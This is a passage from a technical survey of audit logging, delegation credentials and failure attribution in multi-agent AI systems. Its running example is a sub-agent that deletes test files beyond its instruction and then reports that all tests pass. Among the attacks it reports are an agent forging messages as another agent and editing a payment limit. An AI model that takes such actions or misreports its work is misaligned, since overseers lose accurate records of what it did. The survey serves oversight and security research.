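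The draft proposes separate records for interactions, actions, delegations and changes in authorisation. In its sample delegation record, one agent gives another the right to send email until 10:30. The record contains both agents' identifiers, a trace identifier, the previous event, the time, the right and its expiry, but not the task. Messages between agents go in an interaction record, so a reviewer has to join two records to see a whole hand-off. Read in order, the records of changes in authorisation show which permissions were in force at any moment, which would let a reviewer answer a question like the one about the login job cancelled at 10:08.

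Kühlewind and Birkholz designed the system to establish what happened after the fact. They accept that the same records might help someone intervene during a run, but leave that use out of the draft. They acknowledge that the architecture can't help if a service refuses to record what it received or if all the operators involved collude.

Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, proposes something narrower and more concrete: an exact format for log entries. Sharif, who works at the security company CyberSecAI, published it in March and revised it on 19 August, and this version expires on 19 February 2027. Every entry must have twelve fields:

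| Purpose | Mandatory fields |
|---|---|
| Identify the entry | Record identifier, time, session identifier |
| Identify the agent | Agent identifier, software version, level of identity checking |
| Describe the action | Type, details, outcome, whether the entry was written before, during or after the action |
| Connect the entries | Identifier of the previous entry, fingerprint of the previous entry |

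The August revision added a field that records when the software wrote the entry. An entry written after an action can describe a permission check that never took place. One written beforehand is evidence that the check came first, though the recorded time is only as reliable as the software that fills it in. Sharif requires an entry before every delegation in systems that EU law classes as high-risk.

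Delegation is one of seven types of action in the format. A delegation entry must identify the receiving agent, give its level of identity checking and include a fingerprint of the task. The task's text may not appear in the log, though an operator can keep it in a separate system. The format has no dedicated field for the person behind the job.

The format also handles parallel work awkwardly. An entry's "parent" is the entry before it in the session, rather than the step that caused it, which is what "parent" means in a trace. Each session must be a single sequence of entries, so three sub-agents working at once need three sessions, and the orchestrator's delegation entries must refer to them. But the fields listed for a delegation entry don't include one for the new session's identifier. Two companies could both follow the format but put the link in differently named fields, and an auditor's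 software might then fail to connect the sessions.

Other proposals compete with these or would fit into them. Kühlewind and Birkholz name *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) as the main candidate for recording conversations between users and agents. Under *AGTP-LOG* (2026), the platform that runs the log signs the entries, so an agent can't forge its own history. With so many drafts in circulation, an operator that adopts one now may have to convert its logs later.

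### Agent2Agent and the Model Context Protocol

Agents from different companies increasingly communicate through shared protocols. In 2025, the specifications of the two best-known protocols mostly left logging to the companies that use them rather than requiring it.

Agent2Agent, which Google introduced in April 2025, lets one agent send a task to another over the web. Each task has an identifier, and a second identifier groups related tasks. The project's guidance for companies recommends OpenTelemetry, W3C's trace headers and logs that include the task identifier, but an agent can use the protocol without keeping such logs. The receiving agent also doesn't have to reveal its plans, its tools or any further agents it uses. The sender can therefore log what it asked for and what came back, but it can't see hand-offs inside the receiving agent's system.

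Anthropic's Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools and data. It can also connect an agent to another agent that is offered as a tool. The specification recommends that the agent's software log tool use for audit purposes. A tool's server can also send log messages to that software, but this feature is optional, and the server's developers choose what to report. The specification's firmest logging rule is that these messages must not include passwords or personal information.

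OpenTelemetry fills some of the gap with its conventions for the Model Context Protocol, which it added in version 1.39, according to Greptime. TrueFoundry notes that these conventions cover spans on both sides of a connection and the passing of trace context between them. The protocol needs its own way to pass trace context because W3C defined its headers for web requests, and an agent and a tool on the same computer often exchange messages without a web request.

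### Where capture breaks

Recording every request takes a lot of storage and processing, so busy services often keep only a sample. If the orchestrator, the sub-agent and the file service each keep one span in ten and choose independently, the complete chain behind a deletion survives in only one case in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If the other two follow the orchestrator's choice, which is passed in the flag at the end of `traceparent`, the chain survives in one case in ten. However, W3C makes the flag only a recommendation, partly because a service may have less capacity than its callers.

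Some tracing systems wait until a job has finished and keep only the traces that were slow or unusual. They wouldn't reliably keep the login trace, because the job ended normally and the sub-agent reported that all tests passed. Operators should therefore exempt hand-offs and destructive actions from sampling. This need not take much storage if they keep only metadata. At the 588 bytes per event that Mishra and Sharad measured, a million events take up about 0.6 gigabytes.

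Sampling can also separate the text of a hand-off from its metadata. OpenTelemetry recommends that tracing software pass messages to an operator's storage code even when sampling discards the span, so the stored text may have no surviving span that points to it. OpenTelemetry hasn't yet defined a common way for spans to reference stored text.

A trace can also break where work passes from one company to another. Under W3C's rules, a service that receives an invalid `traceparent` starts a new trace, and it may do the same with a valid one to protect privacy or security. An attacker could send forged trace identifiers to confuse the receiver's records, or set the sampled flag on every request to run up its bill. The companies can still connect the two separate traces if both logged another shared identifier, such as an Agent2Agent task ID.

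The richer context that Kühlewind and Birkholz propose makes this problem harder because, as they point out, it would reveal to each outside company how large a job is, how it is organised and which agents took part earlier. They suggest replacing the chain with an opaque identifier when work leaves an organisation. An auditor would then need help from the organisation that can decode the identifier.

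An operator who turns on content capture after a failure gets only the text of later jobs. That text may also be unreadable if the provider encrypts it, as OpenAI does in Codex.

Tracing software records only the actions it can observe. If a sub-agent runs a script that deletes files, the harness can log the command that started the script, but the individual deletions may not be logged. The script could also start another coding agent, which would begin its own trace unless the first harness passed on the identifiers. Independent records from the operating system or the file service can supply what the trace lacks. A crash can also leave a gap, because tracing software normally sends a span to the log only when the work ends. Sharif requires an agent that restarts after a crash to add an entry marking the gap, so that a reviewer at least knows something is missing.

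### What each standard carries

Operators have to combine several of these standards to get a full record of a hand-off. Trace Context and OpenTelemetry are the practical starting point because existing tools support them, but operators also have to add fields for permissions and the person behind the job, and turn on text capture.

| Standard or draft | Link to other steps | Sender and recipient | On whose behalf | Permissions | Instruction text |
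|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace Context | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| OpenTelemetry's AI conventions | Yes, through spans | Recipient; sender through the parent span | No standard field | No standard field | Optional, off by default |
| PROV | Yes | Yes | Yes | No standard field | Can be a "plan" |
| PROV-AGENT | Yes | Yes | Yes, through PROV | No standard field | Yes, as a prompt |
| Kühlewind and Birkholz | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with changes over time | In a separate interaction record |
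| Sharif | Order within a session, and a reference to a parallel session | Yes | No dedicated field | Optional list of constraints | Fingerprint only |
| Agent2Agent | Task identifiers | Through the login to the service, outside the task | No standard field | Outside the task | In the message, with no duty to log it |
| Model Context Protocol | Request identifiers | Names of the connected software | No standard field | Outside the request | In the tool's arguments, if the recipient is offered as a tool |

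## Making the record trustworthy: identity, integrity and completeness

A log can meet every standard and still be wrong. In the login case, the entry for the deletion might name the wrong sub-agent, someone might have edited it afterwards, or the harness might never have written it. A record has identity when a reviewer can verify which agent or person took the action each entry records. It has integrity when nobody can change an entry without leaving evidence, and completeness when every event that matters has an entry.

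### A ledger that named the wrong agent

Engineers often send all messages between agents through a shared checkpoint, partly so that the checkpoint can keep a reliable log. Alzahrani and Alaskar (2026), in *Can the Audit Trail Be Trusted?*, tested this approach on Connexin. They had built Connexin for clinical research, and it had passed its own tests. It runs each agent in an isolated container with its own network. Messages go through a relay, which checks whether the sender may send that type of message to that recipient and writes the decision to a ledger.

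The researchers set four requirements and derived twelve kinds of attack from them. They assumed that an attacker fully controlled one agent, and ran each kind of attack 100 times. They then built a hardened relay and repeated the attacks.

| Requirement | Kinds of attack | Successful attacks, original relay | Successful attacks, hardened relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents stay within their roles | 5 | 0 of 500 | 0 of 500 |
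| The system attributes each action to the right agent | 3 | 200 of 200 | 0 of 300 |
| Agents can't interfere with each other's work | 2 | 200 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Agents can't read the ledger or reach the internet | 2 | 200 of 200 | 0 of 200 |

(One kind of attack, sending a message without credentials, didn't apply to the original relay because it had no credentials.)

The original ledger recorded all 100 forged messages as genuine messages from the impersonated agent. When the attacker marked another agent's messages as handled, the ledger showed ordinary acknowledgements and didn't identify who had made them. When the attacker read another agent's messages, the ledger recorded nothing. A reviewer who relied on this ledger would have blamed the wrong agent and might have replaced a model that wasn't at fault. Alzahrani and Alaskar argue that such a log is worse than none, which seems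 right when other evidence exists, because a reviewer with no log would at least look for that evidence.

The hardened relay gives each agent a secret credential and identifies the sender by that credential, not by the name in the message. It also rejects repeated requests, lets only a mailbox's owner open it, and denies agents access to the ledger. It blocked all 1,200 attempts. When it refused a request, it logged the sender's verified identity next to the claimed one. Hardening the relay took about 80 lines of code. Compared with sending a message directly, the original relay added a median of 0.29 milliseconds per hand-off and the hardened relay added 0.53. With 16 agents sending at once, hardening reduced the number of messages per second by 8%.

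The perfect score is weak evidence about other attacks, since the researchers built the relay to stop these twelve. They also tested it with a scripted attacker and two agents on one computer, with no language model. The original relay's failure is more informative, because a single example shows that a system can confine its agents and still keep false records about them.

### Credentials that carry the delegation chain

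A relay's credentials work inside one system. When a sub-agent calls an outside service, the service also needs to identify whom the agent is acting for. Many services do this with OAuth, a standard that lets a calendar app, for example, read a traveller's itinerary from an airline without the traveller's password. The app presents a token, a piece of data that shows what the app may do.

Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, distinguish between impersonation and delegation. Under impersonation, the sub-agent's token would name only the developer, and the file service's log would show that the developer deleted the test files. Under delegation, the token names both the developer and the agent. The agent's name goes in a field called `act`, short for "actor", and each earlier agent goes in another `act` field nested inside it. In the login case, the token might contain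 this:

```
{
  "sub": "developer@example.com",
  "aud": "file-service",
  "scope": "read edit",
  "act": {
    "sub": "integration-tests-c7",
    "act": {
      "sub": "orchestrator-a1"
    }
  }
}
```

The top-level `sub` identifies the person, `aud` identifies the service that should accept the token, and `scope` lists the permissions. The outer `act` identifies the agent now using the token, and the inner one identifies the previous agent. To get this token, the sub-agent sends the token it received from the orchestrator to an authorisation server, which checks it and issues a new one with the sub-agent added. The file service can then log the whole chain, and it should refuse to delete files because the scope doesn't include that permission.

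The standard treats the earlier agents as "informational only", so a service must ignore them when it decides whether to allow a request. The service also has to trust the last authorisation server to have reported the chain correctly. Two drafts propose ways to reduce the need for this trust. One of them, *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), offers a choice between chains that the authorisation server asserts without proof from the agents and chains in which each agent signs a proof of its own step. The server keeps the fuller history, so an auditor may need its cooperation.

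In *OAuth Actor Receipts for Delegation Provenance* (McGuinness, 2026), the server that adds an agent to the delegation chain instead signs a receipt for that step. The receipts travel with the token, so an auditor can check them even after an intermediate server has shut down. They stop a later server from inventing earlier steps, but they don't help if the server that issued the current token is dishonest, and they don't prove which permissions were in force at each step. McGuinness advises against using receipts when a single company runs all the servers, since its signature on the token already covers the chain.

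A signature from the user would be better evidence that the user delegated anything. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes three linked tokens: one that identifies the user, one that identifies the agent, and a delegation token signed by the user. The delegation token refers to the other two and can contain the agent's limits, an expiry time and a way to cancel the permission. Nian and colleagues point out that this covers the authorisation but not what the agent does afterwards.

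None of these proposals is in general use. According to *AI Identity* (April 2026), no production-ready standard lets every service in a longer chain trace authority back to the person who started the chain.

### Narrowing authority at each hand-off

A token can name every agent correctly and still give the last one more permissions than it needs. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, an agent that only has to summarise a document shouldn't inherit the right to change it. The usual remedy is the rule described earlier, which limits a sub-agent to permissions that everyone above it also has.

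Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, extends this rule to combinations of actions. An agent's scope consists of the resources it may use (R), the types of action it may take (A), the classes of data it may handle (D) and the combinations of actions that it may not perform (X). When an agent with scope 1 delegates to an agent whose role has scope 2, the result is:

(R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

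The first three parts can only shrink, because the sub-agent keeps only what appears in both scopes. The list of forbidden combinations can only grow, so if the orchestrator may read confidential files and may send outside email, but not both in one session, the same ban applies to its sub-agents. Software outside the agents calculates the scope, so an agent can't widen its own. Muruaga's full system, which also checks each action against the user's stated purpose, lowered agents' success at their assigned tasks by 8.6 percentage points in one test setting and 13.9 in another.

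Verifying the identities in a delegation chain doesn't verify that permissions narrowed at each step. In *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026) tested a simulated insurance claim that passed from a client through a patient's agent and a hospital's agent to an insurer's agent. Their checks took a median of 5.11 milliseconds and rejected 14 of 15 hostile conditions. The checks missed the condition in which the hospital's agent had gained the right to approve the reimbursement, because the software verified only that the right parties appeared in the right order.

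In a separate test, the hospital's agent raised the maximum payment from €120 to €9,000, and the altered claim passed every check. The parties protected the authorisation with one shared secret key, so anyone who could check an authorisation could also create a valid one. With a digital signature, the signer creates the signature with a private key, and everyone else checks it with a public key that can't create signatures. If the patient's agent had signed the original limit this way, the hospital's agent couldn't have forged a higher one.

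In *AGENTCAP* (2026), each agent that delegates signs the new permission, and the software rejects any request that would widen authority. Before an action, the software checks every link from the last agent back to the first, including whether anyone has withdrawn a permission.

Even narrow permissions don't stop sub-agents from overspending a shared budget. If €100 remains and two sub-agents may each spend up to €100, each permission is within the limit but together they allow €200. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) points out that the permissions alone can't determine which sub-agent may spend the money. The system needs an up-to-date record of which sub-agent holds the remaining money, and an auditor needs that record to tell which one overspent.

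### Hash chains and signatures

The fingerprints mentioned earlier come from a hash function, which turns an input of any length into a short code of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 32-byte hashes. The same input always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share one. Changing a single character of an instruction changes its hash completely.

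A separate hash for each entry doesn't protect the log as a whole, since someone could delete an entry along with its hash. A hash chain links the entries together. If rᵢ is the i-th record and H is the hash function, then each new hash also depends on the one before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

Suppose the login log has three records: the orchestrator starts the sub-agent (r₁), the sub-agent deletes six files (r₂), and the sub-agent reports success (r₃). Starting from an agreed value h₀, the harness calculates:

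- h₁ = H(h₀, r₁)
- h₂ = H(h₁, r₂)
- h₃ = H(h₂, r₃)

If someone later changes "six files" to "two files" in r₂, both h₂ and h₃ change. Removing or reordering records has the same effect. An auditor who has the original h₃ can recalculate the chain from the records and see that the result doesn't match.

But the auditor must have received h₃ before the change, because someone who controls the whole log can edit r₂, recalculate h₂ and h₃, and produce a consistent chain. A company that sends its latest hash to an outside party once an hour can still rewrite entries added since the last hash was sent without detection.

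Signing the latest hash shows who vouched for the log. It doesn't stop the log's keeper from signing a rewritten version, but the keeper will then have signed two different hashes for a log of the same length. Anyone who kept the first signed hash can prove that the keeper changed the history.

Nian and colleagues rank the protection of records on four levels: none, append-only (the system doesn't let anyone delete or reorder entries), hash-chained and signed. They put signing at the top because outsiders can verify a signed record without relying on the system that produced it. Only two of the approaches they surveyed protected records with cryptography or made changes detectable. Their scale is useful for comparing products but leaves out who holds the signing key and whether anyone else has an earlier hash. If one administrator controls the log and the key, and nobody outside has a copy,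 a signed log gives little protection against that administrator.

### Merkle trees and Certificate Transparency

To confirm that r₂ belongs to a hash chain that ends a million records later, an auditor has to process every record in between. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, calculated that proving the presence of one event in a log of 80 million could take 800 megabytes of data with a hash chain, compared with 3 kilobytes with their alternative.

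They used a form of Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one is left. For four records it looks like this:

```
          top
        /     \
       e       f
      / \     / \
     a   b   c   d
     |   |   |   |
     r1  r2  r3  r4
```

Here a is the hash of r₁, e is the hash of a and b together, and the top hash depends on all four records. To prove that r₃ is in the log, the log's keeper gives the auditor r₃ and the hashes d and e. The auditor hashes r₃ to get c, combines c with d to get f, and combines e with f to get a top hash. If this matches the top hash the auditor already has, r₃ was in the log when the keeper issued that hash.

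Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. The keeper needs three hashes to prove that a record is present in a log of eight, and 20 hashes in a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰). At 32 bytes per hash, the larger proof takes 640 bytes. The auditor sees the text of that record but of no others, so the method suits confidential logs.

Certificate Transparency uses Merkle trees to protect website certificates. A browser relies on a certificate to confirm that it has reached the real website, but the companies that issue certificates sometimes give one to the wrong party. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes public logs that record certificates as companies issue them. A log that accepts a certificate returns a signed timestamp. Anyone with that timestamp can later request proof that the certificate is in the log. If the log can't provide it, the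 timestamp is evidence that the log omitted a certificate it had accepted.

The logs also provide consistency proofs, which show that an earlier version of a log is the beginning of the current one. For a log with 1,048,576 entries, such a proof needs at most 21 hashes. An auditor who saves the top hash every day can therefore confirm that nobody has rewritten old entries, without downloading the log again.

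A dishonest log keeper can still show one version of the log to some readers and another to the rest, and each version will pass every check. Laurie and colleagues leave this problem to other work and treat each log as a trusted party. Crosby and Wallach do not trust the log's keeper, but they need auditors to collect top hashes from many sources and compare them. They also assume that at least one auditor is honest, and they stress that tampering goes undetected if nobody checks the log.

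Finding someone to check delegation records is difficult. Website owners have a reason to watch for certificates issued in their name, whereas a customer harmed by an agent's mistake probably doesn't know that the log exists, and the operator may prefer not to look. A company could send its top hashes to an auditor or regulator without revealing any hand-offs, but someone would have to require this and then do the checking.

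### What an unaltered log can leave out

A hash protects whatever the software put in the log, including false entries, but it does not cover events that never reached the log. If Connexin's original ledger had used a Merkle tree, an auditor could have proved that nobody had altered the 100 forged messages, but all 100 would still have named the wrong sender.

Sequence numbers reveal some omissions. If the sub-agent's harness numbers its actions and the log contains 41, 42 and 44, a reviewer knows that one is missing. The harness has to assign the numbers before it sends the entries, because a log that numbers entries as they arrive will never show a gap. The harness should also write a closing entry with the total, because entries missing from the end leave no gap. Sequence numbers also can't reveal an action that the harness never numbered.

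The orchestrator's harness should also number its hand-offs, because a valid token doesn't show how many sub-agents there were. Prasad and colleagues note that a token proves only one path through a job and can't show whether the orchestrator started another branch in parallel. A reviewer who traces the deletion back to the developer could easily miss a fourth sub-agent that had instructed the third.

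Keeping records on both sides of an exchange, as Kühlewind and Birkholz propose, can reveal what one side omits. If the deletion appears in the file service's log but not in the sub-agent's, the reviewer knows what to investigate. Some mismatches are innocent, such as when a request fails in transit and the harness resends it. But in the login case, the developer's company may run both the agents and the file service, and an administrator with access to both logs could remove the same event from each.

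Records are harder to alter when an independent party keeps them. Kühlewind and Birkholz separate the audit store from the agent because an agent's own records can't settle a dispute with an outsider. At a minimum, the people who run the agents shouldn't be able to change the log. When the operator is a likely suspect, another organisation should keep it. Even then, the keeper has only the records that the agents and services send.

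### Recording an action before it happens

Another way to prevent omissions is to make the log entry a condition of the action. The harness or a gateway writes an entry for the requested deletion, waits for confirmation that the log has stored it, and then lets the deletion proceed. Afterwards it adds the outcome. Muruaga's system, for example, refuses any action for which it can't record evidence. If the system crashes halfway, the log contains a request without an outcome, so the reviewer knows that the deletion may have happened.

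Like any gateway, this misses actions that bypass it, and it also forces agents to stop when the log is unavailable. Some operators may accept unlogged file reads during an outage but not unlogged deletions or payments.

Nian and colleagues measured the delay added by Aegis, a program that checks each tool call before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for human review. Aegis also writes signed, hash-chained records of the tool, its arguments, the output and the decision. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, with 95% of calls delayed by at most 14.7 milliseconds and 99% by at most 23.1. At the median delay, a job with 10,000 calls would take less than two minutes longer, which is small given that each model response takes between one and thirty seconds.

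Aegis works with 14 agent frameworks. It blocked all 48 attacks that the researchers had selected and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). These tests are too small to show how it would perform against attackers who had studied it, but the timing is good evidence that logging first adds an acceptable delay. The records identify the agent that made the call and its session, but not the full chain of hand-offs above it, which is a gap that matters for hierarchical systems.

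### Weak foundations and missing logs

Nian and colleagues also assessed how prepared existing projects are for auditing, using a report from Agent Audit, a program that searches source code for security weaknesses. The report covered six open-source projects: OpenHands, Generative Agents, SWE-agent, Gorilla, MLAgentBench and CodeAct. It listed 617 findings, with 269 rated critical and 134 given the program's highest confidence level. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from the model without checking it.

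The researchers reason that a system without basic security can't produce trustworthy records. This argument holds for some weaknesses, such as agents that don't verify each other's identity, as the Connexin tests showed. It is less convincing for unchecked input, because a harness can run a dangerous command and still log it accurately. The scan didn't measure the quality of any log. Five of the six projects come from papers published in 2023 or 2024, and none is a commercial product, so the count is a poor guide to the systems companies use now.

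Implicit execution tracing is a method for cases where the log is gone and only the agents' final text is left. It slightly shifts each agent's choice of words according to a secret key, creating a statistical pattern that lets an auditor with the keys estimate which agent wrote which passage. In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of the text's tokens (words or parts of words) to the right agent. The passages it identified overlapped with the true ones by 81% to 84%. It also recovered the order of the agents' passages, with similarity scores of 0.91 to 0.95.

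The method did much worse when the researchers removed every agent identifier, scoring between 21.5% and 24.5% on attribution to agents, compared with 0% to 4.2% for other methods. The measure seems to be stricter than simple accuracy, because the other methods scored far below the 17% to 25% expected from picking one of four to six agents at random. If it were simple accuracy, the method's own score would be no better than chance. The researchers tested only accidental damage to the text, and they list deliberate attempts to destroy the pattern as an open problem.

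Nian and colleagues used their own tools in all three experiments and acknowledge that they haven't completely audited any one system. Tracing the text also works only if the operator turned the method on before the agents began work. It can recover the order of passages in a final document, but not the messages the agents sent each other. In the login case, it might confirm that the third sub-agent wrote "All tests pass", but it couldn't recover the instruction that led to the deletion.

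## Finding the cause of a failure afterwards

Even when the record of a failed run is complete and accurate, someone has to find the mistake in it. A long run can have more than a hundred steps, and an early error may have no visible effect until the end. In failure attribution, as researchers call this search, a person or a model has to identify the responsible agent and the decisive step, where that agent made the mistake that caused the failure.

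### The decisive step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave a definition that many later studies use. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a failed run τ, replace the action of agent i at step t with a correct one, and assume that the later steps adapt to the correction. Call the corrected run τ′. The mistake is decisive if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0.

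If several mistakes meet this condition, the earliest one counts as the cause. In the login case, the orchestrator could have saved the files by writing a precise instruction at 10:04, and the sub-agent could have saved them by asking before it deleted anything at 10:09. Under this definition, the orchestrator is to blame, as it will be whenever the instruction and the work were both faulty, because the instruction always comes first.

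In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a different rule for their benchmark, TraceElephant, and look for the step at which failure became inevitable. If one agent states a false fact and a fact-checking agent misses it, they blame the checker, because the system could still have recovered until the check failed. If the login job had included an agent that approved deletions, the same record would put the blame on the orchestrator under Zhang and colleagues' rule and on the approver under TraceElephant's. A score on either benchmark therefore partly measures agreement with that benchmark's rule for assigning blame.

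### Where the correct answers come from

To score an investigator, researchers need failed runs whose causes they already know, and many rely on experts to identify those causes. For the Who&When benchmark, Zhang and colleagues had three experts label 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. The experts each spent 23 to 31 hours, were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels, and settled those by discussion. TraceElephant has 220 labelled failures. Before discussion, its annotators' agreement was 0.72 on which agent caused the failure and 0.64 on which step, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Long coding runs seem to be harder to judge. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports agreement of 0.67 on coding runs that averaged 120 steps, compared with 0.91 on other runs that averaged 29 steps.

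*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) argues that many failures have no single correct diagnosis. Three experts went through 289 runs and marked every step they thought had led to failure. All three marked only 16.2% of the marked steps, and 56.1% were marked by just one expert. In one example, one analyst expects the agents to start by searching the web, while another accepts starting with code. These figures probably overstate the disagreement about the main cause, because the experts could mark as many steps as they liked. Still, they are a good reason for a reviewer to report a ranked list of possible causes, with an explanation for each, rather than a single cause.

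Researchers can also insert errors into successful runs and keep only the runs that then fail, so that the cause of each failure is known. According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failures produced this way, far more than experts could label by hand.

### The first results on Who&When

Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of using a language model as the investigator, mainly with GPT-4o:

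- All-at-once: the model reads the whole log and names the agent and the step.
- Step-by-step: the model reads the log in order and stops at the first step it considers a mistake.
- Binary search: the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this with that half until one step is left.

All-at-once identified the agent most accurately, at 53.5%, and step-by-step identified the step most accurately, at 14.2%. Random guessing would have identified the step 11.6% of the time. Each figure is the average of four results, covering two kinds of system, each with and without the correct answer to the original task. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods scored close to zero.

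The methods did better when their results were pooled across many failures. On the logs of one hand-built system, all three correctly identified the agent that made the most decisive errors. That could help an operator choose which agent to improve, but it wouldn't explain a particular failure.

Also in May 2025, *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could locate errors in 148 long traces that people had annotated. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%. Much stronger models have appeared since, so neither benchmark's first results show what models can do now.

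### Results in 2026

By October 2026, the best methods found the exact step that caused the failure in about half of the Who&When cases. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) identified the correct step in 52.7% of cases and the correct agent in 72.3%. It first maps which steps used each step's results. A model then lists suspicious steps and traces where each possible error came from and what it affected. Finally, the model predicts which correction would have turned the failure into a success.

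In one example, an agent retrieves a film ranking at step 12. At step 16, another agent compares two rankings but leaves out the film *Demon Slayer*, which is in the retrieved table, and the system gives a wrong count at step 19. Following the links back from step 19 leads to step 16, and comparing that step with its input shows that the agent that retrieved the table did not cause the error.

Better models explain only part of the improvement. With the same model that reached 52.7%, the three methods from 2025 found the correct step in 17.9% to 31.5% of cases. All-at-once had the lowest score, although its answer was within one step of the correct one 46.7% of the time. But in a hierarchical system, an error of one step can put the blame on the wrong agent, because neighbouring steps may be an instruction and the work that followed it.

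Two other studies support the figure of about half. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) filters out irrelevant steps before the investigation and reports finding the step that caused the failure in 50.0% of cases. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports 55.2% on the part of Who&When with automatically generated systems, whose runs are short. Much of that result came from turning the log into a graph that the model could explore, since the same model found 46.4% with less help.

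Scores on TraceElephant are lower. Chen and colleagues' best method found the step in 33.3% of cases and the agent in 66.7% when given the correct answer to the original task. The method reran the system from a suspected step with the mistake corrected and checked whether the next three steps improved. Their main tests used GPT-4o, now an old model. But Zhu and Pu (2026), in *TelemetrySuffBench*, tested five newer models on almost the same failures, without rerunning anything, and the models found the step in only 9.6% to 24.3% of cases.

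### Why planted errors are easier to find

The method in *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the exact step at fault in 90.9% of the text runs in Who&When Pro. When trained and tested on TraceElephant, where the failures arose naturally, it found the exact step in 27.1% of runs.

In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) offer a convincing explanation for such gaps. They trained a simple classifier that reads each step separately, so it can't check a step against earlier ones. In the two Who&When Pro systems that record the agents' reasoning, it found 100% and 95.2% of the planted errors. In one of them, the recorded reasoning stopped right after the planted error in 310 of 311 runs because of how the benchmark's builders had inserted the error. Models trained on that system's labels scored at least 99.7%, then lost 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added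 reasoning to the later steps.

RecordRoute also scores each step separately, using its words and fragments of words. It still found 86.8% of the planted errors when Duan and colleagues hid the words that carry the content. On eight systems absent from its training data, it found 49.0%, while always naming the last step would have found 49.4%. It beat a rival trained method on seven of the eight, so it had learned something general, but the 90.9% score is a poor guide to how well it would investigate a real failure. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) recommends comparing every score with that of the best rule that guesses from a step's position alone.

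### What investigators lose without the text

The most direct way to measure the value of the instruction text would be to remove only that text from a set of records and see how much worse investigators do. No published experiment appears to have done this, but two come close.

Chen and colleagues removed the agents' inputs from the TraceElephant records. These inputs include the instructions and messages that each agent received, along with the rest of its context. Accuracy fell from 30% to 19% for the step and from 66% to 56% for the agent. Removing the description of the system as well, such as its list of agents and their standing prompts, lowered the step figure to 17%. (The improvement of 76% that the paper advertises is relative, from 17% to 30%.)

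This test removed the whole context, including the instructions agents received, but an orchestrator's instructions stayed in the record as part of its own output. The loss therefore mostly shows the value of knowing what information each agent had when it acted. In the login case, that would include the payments team's note.

Zhu and Pu tested five models on 216 artificial failures in which one component chooses a wrong reference and a later step, working correctly, then updates the wrong record. With everything visible, the models found the origin in 33.8% to 97.2% of cases. With only metadata, including tool names and arguments, they still detected nearly every failure but found the origin in at most 0.5% of cases. In 97.9% of these metadata-only answers, they named the step that updated the wrong record. A model given only metadata from the login case would probably make the same kind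 of mistake and identify the third sub-agent as the origin, because that sub-agent is closest to the damage.

Zhu and Pu also removed one kind of information at a time. Without the field that contained the faulty choice, every model scored zero. Removing the links between steps did much less harm, leaving scores between 56.2% and 100%, probably because the order of the steps was still visible. In a shortened record that kept the choices and their sources, removing the names and roles of the components lowered scores from 86.1–100% to 5.6–61.8%.

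When Zhu and Pu hid all the content in the TraceElephant failures, accuracy in identifying both the step and the component fell to zero. Answers that declined to name a cause counted as wrong, so a careful person might still learn something from metadata. In the artificial failures, the missing content was a short reference, not an instruction in ordinary language. The two experiments are good evidence that investigators need content, but they don't show how much accuracy would be lost by hiding instructions alone. Chen and colleagues' records contain everything needed to test this.

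Missing evidence also leads some models to blame an agent without grounds. Zhu and Pu built pairs of records that looked identical even though the failures had different causes, and told the models to say when the evidence was insufficient. On the more detailed pairs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max named a single cause every time. Claude Opus 5 named a single cause in 12.5% of cases, and in none when the prompt told it to rule out the alternatives first.

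### Recording what passes between model calls

Most of these methods have to infer how information travelled through a run. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, propose that the harness record it directly. Between model calls, the harness moves information among the agent's current context, session history, long-term memory and outside environment. They call each movement a state transfer and define a record for eight kinds of transfer.

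| Transfer | What can go wrong | Main contents of the record |
|---|---|---|
| Observation: a tool result or web page enters the context | It contains planted instructions | Source, trust label, fingerprint |
| Context assembly: the harness loads rules, tool descriptions and memories | Nothing enforces a written rule | Fingerprints of the loaded material, control that enforces each rule |
| Compaction: a summary replaces older text | The summary drops a user's restriction | Restrictions kept and dropped, link to the full text |
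| Memory write: the agent saves something for later | It saves false or planted content | Sources, writer, result of any check |
| Consolidation: the system merges memories | A claim loses the limits on its use | Sources, authority label, withdrawn entries |
| Action: the agent uses a tool | The action has no valid approval | Tool, arguments, inputs, approval and how often the agent has used it |
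| Rollback: the system returns to an earlier state | Data left in the model's cache still affects its decisions | Identifiers of the restored files, memory and cache |
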